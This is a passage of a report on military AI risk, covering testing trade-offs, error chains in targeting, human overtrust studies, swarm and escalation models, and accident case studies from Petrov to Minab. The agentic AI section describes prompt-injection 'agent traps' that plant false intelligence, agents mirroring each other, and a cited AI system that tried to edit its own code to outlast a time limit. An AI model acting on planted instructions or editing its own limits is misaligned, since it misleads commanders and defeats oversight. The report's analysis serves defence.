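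Deveraux's own examples show that the risk depends heavily on the details of a deployment. In one, munitions monitor an enemy supply route and may attack whenever they detect three or more vehicles together. A column of aid lorries or fleeing families would also meet that criterion. Limiting the deployment to the length of an offensive would shorten the period of risk, but families also flee during offensives. Deveraux acknowledges that some strikes might happen without anyone knowing, and he suggests surveillance afterwards to check them. Without it, those strikes would go unreported and the accountability pillar could not be applied to them.

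### The case for fielding early

Testing delays useful weapons, and people may die during the delay. Soldiers may have to clear a street on foot, or a city may go without interceptors. An army may also keep using artillery that is less precise than the drone it is testing, which would kill more civilians. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, saying, as quoted by Military Times, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Even War on the Rocks, which criticises the Pentagon's lack of preparation, considers the removal of many old barriers overdue.

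Early use also produces evidence that a test range can't. Engineers may not think of putting tyres on tanks until an enemy does it, and they can only guess how tired crews will use the controls. The Department of War wants feedback from operators "within days not years". *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes cheap, semi-autonomous drones as already reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, so if an army waits for complete tests, the conditions it tested for may be out of date.

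Whether to field a weapon now or test it first depends on how likely a hidden fault is and how soon someone would notice it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a drone would save five soldiers' lives a month and full testing takes six months. Waiting would then mean 30 more soldiers die. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the drone has a fault that would kill 200 civilians before anyone noticed, and that testing would find it. Fielding the drone now would kill 40 civilians on average, so waiting is better. If the chance of a fault is 10 percent, or if the army would notice after 100 deaths, the average falls to 20 and fielding the drone now is better. These numbers are invented, and many people would object to trading soldiers' lives against civilians' in this way. An army that cuts its testing staff will know less about both the chance of a fault and how soon someone would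 notice it.

Evidence from early use helps only if the right people see it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon took 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports off its public website, saying that adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from them. The concern is plausible, but outside researchers, and probably many allies, lost a way to learn from earlier mistakes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments unsure how well their AI weapons work may seek out conflicts to test them in.

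### What staged fielding can settle

An army can deploy AI weapons gradually instead of fielding a full stock now or none until testing ends. It can begin with a few weapons, short flights, a remote area and a pilot ready to take over, then relax these limits as results come in. A trial like Sweden's in January 2026 could serve as an early stage. A drone on a snowy test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the drone's limits, and a pilot stood by with a continuous connection, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

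Some of the Pentagon's critics also want testing done in stages. In a separate report on test policy, GAO recommended repeated rounds of testing, early delivery of a basic version and continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

Staged fielding is good at finding common faults, such as a link that drops behind buildings or a control that crews misread, but it takes much longer to rule out rare ones. If a weapon makes a wrongful strike on 3 percent of flights, there is still about a 5 percent chance that 100 flights will pass without one (0.97¹⁰⁰), so 100 clean flights can't reliably exclude that error rate. For an error rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about 3,000 flights to bring the chance of a clean record down to the same 5 percent. The count has to restart after any update that changes how the weapon selects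 targets, so an army that updates every month may never complete enough flights to rule out rare faults, even if it repeats its assessments during use.

The results from each test stage also apply mainly to the conditions of that stage. Ten-minute flights provide little evidence about the sixth hour, and a standby pilot may quietly correct mistakes that would go uncorrected in an unsupervised weapon. The conflict clock is the hardest to test, because nobody can stage a real crisis. In the invented border example, a patrol would meet about 12 warning shots in a calm year and have a 29 percent chance of never firing back. Its operators could then truthfully report a perfect record, even though the same patrol would have a 92 percent chance of firing back at least once in the first month of a standoff. Permission to patrol in peacetime should therefore lapse when a crisis begins, until someone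 with authority decides again.

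## What can go wrong when AI systems interact?

In most of the examples so far, the munition has found its own target, but other software may decide where to send it. Russian reconnaissance drones use AI to recognise objects and pass coordinates to Lancet loitering munitions, according to Army Technology, as cited by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. Armies are also adding AI to the stages in between, such as tracking targets, ranking them and planning routes. A mistake at one stage can spread to the next, and if the enemy also uses AI, that mistake can trigger an automatic response.

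### From sensor to weapon

Like the parts of the brigade's artillery software, each system in this invented case works as designed. A farm trailer carrying a long pipe stands beside a barn:

1. A reconnaissance drone's software labels the trailer a towed gun, with a confidence score of 0.62. The radio link is weak, so the drone sends the label, score and coordinates without the picture.
2. An hour later, another drone with the same model films the trailer and sends the same label.
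3. Ranking software at headquarters counts two sightings, discards the scores and puts the "gun" near the top of its list.
4. An officer approves the target. The crew expects to find a gun there, so it sets the munition to accept a weak match.
5. The munition's software matches the pipe to a gun barrel, and the munition dives.

The low score was a useful warning, but the officer and crew never saw it. The army could reduce this risk by keeping the score and picture with the label, and by treating two sightings from the same model as little more evidence than one.

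Suppose that detection, ranking and the final match are each right 95 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are right in about 86 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and about 143 targets in 1,000 have at least one mistake. With ten such steps, about 60 percent of cases would be free of mistakes.

The independence assumption is often wrong, because systems on the same side may share training images, maps, satellite navigation or a whole model. This can improve the chain's overall result. The chain handles 95 percent of cases without a mistake if all three steps fail on exactly the same cases, but only 85 percent if their failures never overlap.

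Shared weaknesses do more damage when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a munition dives only if three recognisers all identify a vehicle as a target, and each recogniser mistakes one in 20 civilian vehicles for a target.

| How the recognisers fail | Chance that all three are wrong about a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 8,000 |
| Independently, except that 1 percent of vehicles fool all three | About 1 in 100 |
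| Always on the same vehicles | 1 in 20 |

If AI systems share a blind spot for one vehicle in a hundred, they are about 80 times more likely to make a mistake together. An army could have this problem even if it buys from three suppliers, since all three may have trained their systems on the same images.

An enemy can also create a blind spot deliberately. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) cites research suggesting that one poisoned item of training data can affect millions of downstream applications. A RAND Europe study among UNIDIR's conference posters (2026) finds that every military AI capability also gives adversaries something new to manipulate. If several systems share a model, an enemy who learns to fool one of them can probably fool the rest.

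### Does a human check restore safety?

An officer who reviews every target could catch many of the 143 mistakes. If the officer spotted 70 percent of them without seeing the software's answer, 43 would get through. But the officer does see that answer, and may drop a correct objection because of it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people react when a machine contradicts them about a target. Participants played a drone operator for 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds apiece, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

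A robot then agreed or disagreed with participants at random. They answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

| | Experiment 1: 135 people in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
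| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, participants who had heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 68 percent of their answers with a talking humanoid and 65 percent with a plain machine that showed its answers as text. Ordinary targeting software might therefore well have a similar effect.

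Some deference is reasonable. When two equally good observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, so switching answers in half of those cases would do no harm on average. But participants had no evidence that the robot was accurate, and those in the second experiment still rated its ability above their own (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5). They also never learned which answers had been right, as can happen to drone crews who lose their video before impact.

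Participants who changed their first answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100, compared with 66. A human check may therefore be weakest on ambiguous images, where it matters most. Participants were less willing to change a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, which would give civilians some protection in practice.

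If the officer reviewing the 143 mistakes dropped 60 percent of correct objections, about 103 mistakes would get through instead of 43. The check would still help, but much less than the officer's unaided skill suggests. The 60 percent rate comes from a study of civilians. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the study's task did not resemble real military targeting and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

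*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) did study military participants, but they faced a different kind of decision. For three months, 62 US cadets trained in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then considered an imaginary war with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians (about six million deaths in total) to saving all the soldiers (about four million). The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

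Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human (20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answers, compared with 10 of the 21 advised by the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, and 16 of them returned to their original answers.

The dilemma has no correct answer, so it cannot show whether cadets would catch a machine's mistake. Every cadet received advice, so the result doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without it. Still, the result gives little reason to think that military training or long experience with a machine makes people resistant to its advice.

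Turning off an AI system may not restore its users' independent judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, and made similar errors on ambiguous cases.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Deliberation may help, but participants in their study had already committed to an answer before the robot gave a different one, and most still changed theirs. An army could go further by recording the officer's first answer and, whenever the machine's answer differs, having a second officer judge the image without seeing either. That takes time and staff, so it suits a planned strike better than an attack already under way.

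### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. According to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, Russia's war has increased interest in swarms, and Ukraine's defence industry is trying to develop autonomous ones.

Groups can behave in ways that their members do not, which researchers call emergence. Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at the Stockholm institute SIPRI give the example of an ant colony, which has abilities that no single ant has. They also cite an experiment in which a population of language models developed shared social conventions without central coordination. Language models exchanging text are very different from armed drones, but a rough model shows how emergence could also occur in a drone swarm.

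Suppose engineers program each drone to join in when it sees a neighbour dive at a target, because one warhead may not stop a tank. To prevent the whole swarm from diving at once, they make each neighbour join in only one time in ten. If five neighbours can see each dive, a dive triggers 0.5 more on average. One mistaken dive then leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 dives, including the first.

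If the drones fly closer together, so that 15 neighbours can see each dive, a dive triggers 1.5 more on average. In a very large swarm, about six in ten mistaken dives would start a chain that did not die out by itself. Only the spacing has changed, not the drones' sensors, software or error rate. Testing one drone would reveal nothing about this danger, and testing six could make the swarm look fairly safe.

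Coordination can also prevent mistakes. If three drones must each identify a target from a different angle before any of them may dive at it, one drone's mistake does no harm unless the others make the same mistake. An assessor needs to know the rule by which drones influence each other, how many can do so at once, and what happens when some lose contact.

### When the other side's AI replies

Software on opposing sides can also set off a chain of reactions that neither side fully controls. For example, one of the two rival patrol boats in the strait might fire a burst by mistake. Each boat's software then responds with a multiple of the other's last move, where *a* is the multiplier for side A and *b* for side B.

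If A fires x rounds, B answers with bx, and A then answers with abx. After n full exchanges, A fires (ab)ⁿx rounds. The exchange dies out if ab is below 1, stays level if ab equals 1 and grows if ab is above 1. The table shows the size of A's reply compared with its first burst, assuming each move takes half a second.

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | After 10 seconds | After one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
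| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 times | Almost nothing |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 times | Almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 2.2 times | About 100 times |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 times | About 93,000 times |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real boats would run out of ammunition long before they fired 93,000 times as many rounds, and their responses would not stay in a fixed ratio. The model also puts every move on one scale, although ramming a boat and jamming its radar are hard to compare.

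Even so, the model illustrates a real problem for assessors. If *a* is 0.9, side A's software always fires less than it has received, so it would look restrained in any test of it alone. But the exchange still grows if *b* is 1.2, and A's assessor probably doesn't know *b*.

Small errors of perception can also cause escalation. Suppose both sides set their software to answer with 95 percent of the fire they receive, but their sensors overestimate incoming fire by 10 percent. Each side then returns 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, times what it actually received. The exchange grows by about 9 percent with each pair of replies, although both governments ordered restraint.

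A person who needs a minute to read an alert, work out what happened and give an order would act only after 120 moves. If officers took an hour over each move, the same number would take five days, giving their governments time to talk. In this model, decision speed determines how far an exchange grows before anyone can change *a* or *b*, but not whether it grows.

Software that learns could change these multiples without anyone ordering it to. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI imagine two states that use AI agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, and the defending agent might learn that striking back protects the network better than blocking. An exchange that used to die out could then escalate and have effects beyond the computers themselves.

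### Does speed make escalation likelier?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has popularised the term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates at machine speed, by analogy with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. A stock exchange can respond to a crash by suspending trading for everyone. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, note that automating more military decisions makes it harder to step in and stop escalation, and that the consequences could be worse in war than in finance because no overarching authority can enforce a fail-safe between warring parties.

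Speed can also make waiting look dangerous. Suppose a government receives a warning that a rival is about to attack its missile sites. If the attack would take an hour to arrive, officials can spend 20 minutes checking the warning and still respond. If it would take five minutes, they could lose the missiles while checking, so they may be tempted to launch on a false alarm. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz links this kind of instability to the fear of losing a war fought at machine speed, which a government can have before either side has fired.

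Rickli and Knappe are particularly concerned about aggression short of open war, where AI agents could misread ambiguous signals. They also argue that governments may use force more readily if machines bear some of the losses. In *AI in military decision-making* (2025), Garcia considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk. In October 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, warned that AI was crowding out human judgement in military decisions, including nuclear ones (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

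No war is known to have started this way, so the argument that one could rests mostly on reasoning, accidents in other fields and simulated crises in which language models escalated. This is enough to justify precautions but not to estimate how likely such a war is.

Faster analysis could instead give leaders more time to think. Suppose missiles will land in 30 minutes, staff need 15 minutes to analyse the warning, and carrying out an order takes five. Leaders have ten minutes to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to three minutes would give them 22. They could use that time to check another sensor or call the other government.

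Fast defences may also help, because a government that expects to shoot down the first missiles has less reason to launch its own on a doubtful warning. But automatic defences make mistakes too, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that faster analysis could also help peacekeepers and provide evidence for mediators, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

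This argument is sound if the deadline stays the same and leaders keep the time they save. If the enemy also speeds up, cutting the warning from 30 minutes to 15, leaders in the example have only seven minutes left, less than they had without the software. Armies may also use the saved time to fire sooner. In UA.News' *UNIDIR director warns machine warfare is approaching*, Geiss describes military AI as mainly a competition for speed, including a shorter interval between detecting a target and firing. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* criticises a planning project meant to let commanders make critical decisions at "machine speed", because war also depends on politics, culture and judgement.

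Speed is more dangerous in some parts of the decision cycle than in others. People can consider a fast estimate of where a missile will land, but a fast automatic launch leaves them nothing to decide. An assessor should therefore record separately how quickly a system analyses information and how quickly it may act without approval.

### Possible brakes

Several measures could stop an exchange from growing or at least give people time to intervene.

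| Brake | Effect in the two-sided model | Can one side use it alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after a set number of moves | Reduces *a* to zero until a person decides | Yes | The enemy may keep attacking |
| Limit on automatic return fire | Lowers *a* or caps the size of each reply | Yes | The safe value of *a* depends on the enemy's *b* |
| Crisis channel | Lets governments lower *a* and *b* together | No | It works at human speed |

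SIPRI describes "circuit breakers" that AI companies already use, which call for human intervention when an agent crosses a set threshold. A similar device on a patrol boat could stop its guns after ten moves, which would take five seconds at half a second per move. Even with *ab* at 1.21, the exchange would have grown only about 2.6 times by then, compared with 93,000 times after a minute.

The drawback is that a boat under real attack would stop defending itself. A navy could lessen this risk by letting the boat keep shooting down incoming missiles while it waits for permission to fire on the other boat.

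Limiting return fire can contain an exchange without a complete stop. If side A answers with at most half of what it received, the exchange shrinks as long as B answers with less than double what A fired. A fixed cap also works, and A can set one without knowing *b*, the ratio of B's fire to A's. If A never fires more than ten rounds in reply and *b* is 1.2, B never answers with more than 12, although the two boats could keep shooting at that level until someone stopped them. An enemy who learned the cap could exploit it by attacking with more force than the boat may answer, so a government might announce that a cap exists but keep the number secret.

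Crisis channels let leaders explain an incident and agree to stop. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* describes a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety issues that could threaten national security. A telephone call can't interrupt moves that take half a second, so a channel is most useful after an automatic pause. Leaders also have to believe each other, and they may not, because a government would blame a software mistake whether the incident was an accident or a deliberate probe.

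Governments could agree on some rules before a crisis, such as a minimum distance between uncrewed boats or a signal that a boat has stopped firing. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists possible measures of this general kind for reducing mistrust between states and surveys how acceptable they would be. Boulanin and colleagues suggest behavioural norms for AI agents and neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact. Rival armed forces are unlikely to hand over their combat software for such tests, but allies could test theirs together, and rivals might agree on distances and signals without revealing any code.

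### What agentic AI adds

UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives and act autonomously to achieve them, rather than only processing information. UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examines what these systems can do, the risks they pose to international peace and security, and possible safeguards.

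In an ordinary targeting chain, engineers decide what each system sends and to which other systems. An agent built on a language model can choose its own tools, write to other agents and change its plan, so an assessor can't list every interaction beforehand. Rickli and Knappe describe several ways these interactions could go wrong.

An "agent trap" hides instructions in material that an agent is likely to read. For example, an agent that searches the web for intelligence might open a page planted by the enemy and then report that a civilian bridge carries troops. A planning agent could pass the report to a targeting agent, which would receive it as a message from its own side. In one study that Rickli and Knappe cite, attackers could compromise every multi-agent system tested by exploiting trust between agents.

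Agents can also lose their independence without enemy interference. In "echoing", an agent abandons its assigned role and starts to mirror the agent it is talking to. If a headquarters used one agent to draft a plan and another to criticise it, the critic might agree with everything. An officer who took their agreement as confirmation would make the same mistake as the software that counted two sightings of the trailer.

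In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe judged many military uses of agentic AI to be experimental. They expected better planning and decision support within one to three years, but considered autonomous decentralised swarms speculative and more than three years away. The US Department of War's strategy, as they quote it, nonetheless calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and China's armed forces are exploring collaboration between agents. Six cybersecurity agencies, including ones from the United States and Britain, advise organisations to use agentic AI mainly for low-risk tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Choosing targets is clearly not a low-risk task. The agencies also advise against giving agentic AI unrestricted access to sensitive data.

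Agents could also weaken the circuit breakers meant to stop them. Rickli and Knappe cite an experiment in which an AI system doing scientific research under a time limit tried to change its own code so that it could run for longer. A circuit breaker is unreliable if the agent can edit it, so engineers should put it in separate hardware or software that the agent has no permission to change. This follows Stix and colleagues' approach of removing every permission that a task doesn't require.

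Crisis channels may become less useful too. Rickli and Knappe warn that it could be technically difficult to establish whom an agent represents or for whom it carried out an attack. Armed forces would need secure records of who deployed each agent, what orders it received and which other agents it contacted. Without them, a leader using a crisis channel might not know whether their own side had started the exchange of attacks.

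## What do past accidents show about combined risks?

Armed forces have relied on automated warning and weapon systems for decades, and official investigators have reconstructed some of the failures almost second by second. Their findings show how the operating environment, the timing of deployment and interaction with other systems combined in these failures.

It helps to ask which single change would probably have prevented each accident. Removing any one fault would have been enough if the harm required several at once, but would have achieved little if each fault was sufficient by itself. The answer is partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun the accident with that change made.

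### The false Soviet warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was supposed to report the alert as a confirmed strike. He refused, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. According to Arab News, the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

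The operating environment caused the error, and the timing made it more dangerous. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. Interaction with other systems did little harm, because Oko sent its warning to a person and not to a system that could launch missiles.

Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear strike, though Arab News credits him with doing so. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to persuade Soviet leaders, and a few minutes later ground radars would have shown no missiles. But Petrov told the BBC 30 years later that nobody would have contradicted him, so the later checks may have been weak. The familiar account also relies heavily on his memories.

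A second satellite watching from another angle would very probably have exposed the false alarm, since the same reflection would not have reached both. Whether it would have prevented a war is much less certain, because nobody knows how likely a war was. Petrov's reasoning was less reliable than its result suggests, because it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

### Iran Air 655

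On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Airbus that had taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, displays and weapon control.

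| Time (GMT) | The airliner | The *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Takes off, transmitting a civilian code | Radar detects it 47 nautical miles away |
| 06:50 | Continues on its route | An operator picks up a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | Is 28 miles from the ship | The captain says he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | Climbs through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire at 20 miles |
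| 06:53 | Is about 15 miles away, still climbing | An operator starts reporting that it is descending |
| 06:54 | Reaches 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit it 8 miles from the ship |

All of the roughly 290 people on board died.

The fighter code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was also an air base. The operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner, so it may have kept picking up signals from around the airfield. The weather that day also carried signals unusually far.

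The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the operator's own screen would have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of an attack misreads the data to fit that belief. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display, and the large screens the captain was using could not show altitude in real time.

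Several innocent facts looked threatening together. The airliner was heading towards the *Vincennes*, but the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of a civilian airway, so any airliner on that route would have seemed to approach it. Nobody on the aircraft answered the warnings. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The captain was still directing the battle with the gunboats when he learned of the aircraft, about four minutes before he decided to fire.

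People repeated one another's errors, much as the software did in the farm trailer example, although no other AI systems were involved. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Fogarty's team could not determine whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into adding a label to the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The label would have had perhaps about an even chance of preventing the airliner's shootdown. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the crew would still have treated a climbing aircraft as potentially hostile and it was close enough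 to attack.

Crowe also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data, so an assessment of the equipment alone could have missed the danger. His first public account had wrongly described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

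During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. On 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

The crew sent the Tornado a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen. The Royal Air Force inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to a summary published by the UK Ministry of Defence. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

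The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed without anyone noticing. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also working alone, because vital parts of its communications system were still in transit to the Gulf. Without a link to battalion headquarters, the battery may have found it harder to receive another set of identification codes. The faults compounded one another because the aircraft could not identify itself and the battery's crew could not check with headquarters. The American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), emphasises the IFF failure, while the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

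In early April, Patriot crews shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes another incident between the two shootdowns, in which a friendly Patriot battery's radar targeted an American F-16 and set off an automatic alert in the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was an enemy's and fired a missile at the battery.

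Real targets were rare, as in the example of a town with few military vehicles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, shot down friendly aircraft. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate is one in 20,500, which could make the system's performance look excellent. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war.

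*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an Army Research Laboratory assessment of why the Patriot shootdowns happened. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the fault and trainers did not teach crews about it. Crews practised routine drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley therefore cautions against blaming the operators too much.

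Holding fire briefly would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, so this judgement is stronger than the one about the *Vincennes*. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. The public evidence about the F/A-18 is more limited, and the Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

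### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Share trading is a useful comparison because exchanges record every transaction. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling amid worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a leading share index and worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described what followed in a joint report that September.

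The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell in fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program's sales target rises from 900 to 1,800, even if the extra trades are the same contracts being resold.

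In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and then recovered.

The damage had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' software stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, which left few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent above or below their level a few minutes earlier.

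Interaction was the main factor here, but the operating environment and timing strengthened its effect. The market was already short of buyers, and the selling program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of similar size. Setting a minimum price in the program would probably have prevented the worst of the fall. This judgement is only moderately secure because the exchange's owner disputed that the sale caused the crash. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders in the same market.

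The evidence that the pause helped is better, since prices reversed direction as soon as it ended, though they might have done so anyway. The pause lasted only five seconds, but that was long enough for some buyers to return to a market where software traded in fractions of a second.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, most of them children. Within two weeks, a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Four months after the strike, the government had still not released a final account, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

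More detail emerged in September, when officials described the unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. Their account, as relayed by Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, begins long before the war:

1. The building had been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest.
2. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings.
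3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
4. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the database.
5. In 2026, planners still had the site listed as a military target.

The role of AI is less clear. Central Command used the Maven system to help choose its roughly 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours, but the US government had not officially disclosed whether it used AI for this strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described heavy reliance on AI and said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

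Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. The officials' account suggests a kind of automation bias that an accuracy test would miss, because staff seem to have trusted the software to do a check that it did not do.

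Timing mattered too, as the officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. The failure in interaction was that the analyst's warning never reached the targeting database.

If the officials' account is right, correcting the database would probably have prevented the strike. Checking recent images before the attack might also have prevented it. Assuming ten minutes per target, which is a guess, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. This suggests that such checks were possible even in a very large opening assault.

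The legal consequences are still undecided. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Minab strike and a second strike.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had sent it towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and it had no radio link to them. Near the station, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

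This account comes from a New York Times investigation reported in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials and specialists examined the wreckage and found cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator. Two of the drones contained an Nvidia minicomputer, a model not sold in Russia but available through resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The minicomputer's memory was unencrypted, so investigators could read which objects the software was set to detect. An expert at a Washington research institute called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

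The physical evidence of the drone's autonomy is fairly strong, though it comes from one side in the war. The evidence that autonomous target selection caused the deaths is weaker. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station. That is a steering failure, so the software may still have recognised the tanks correctly.

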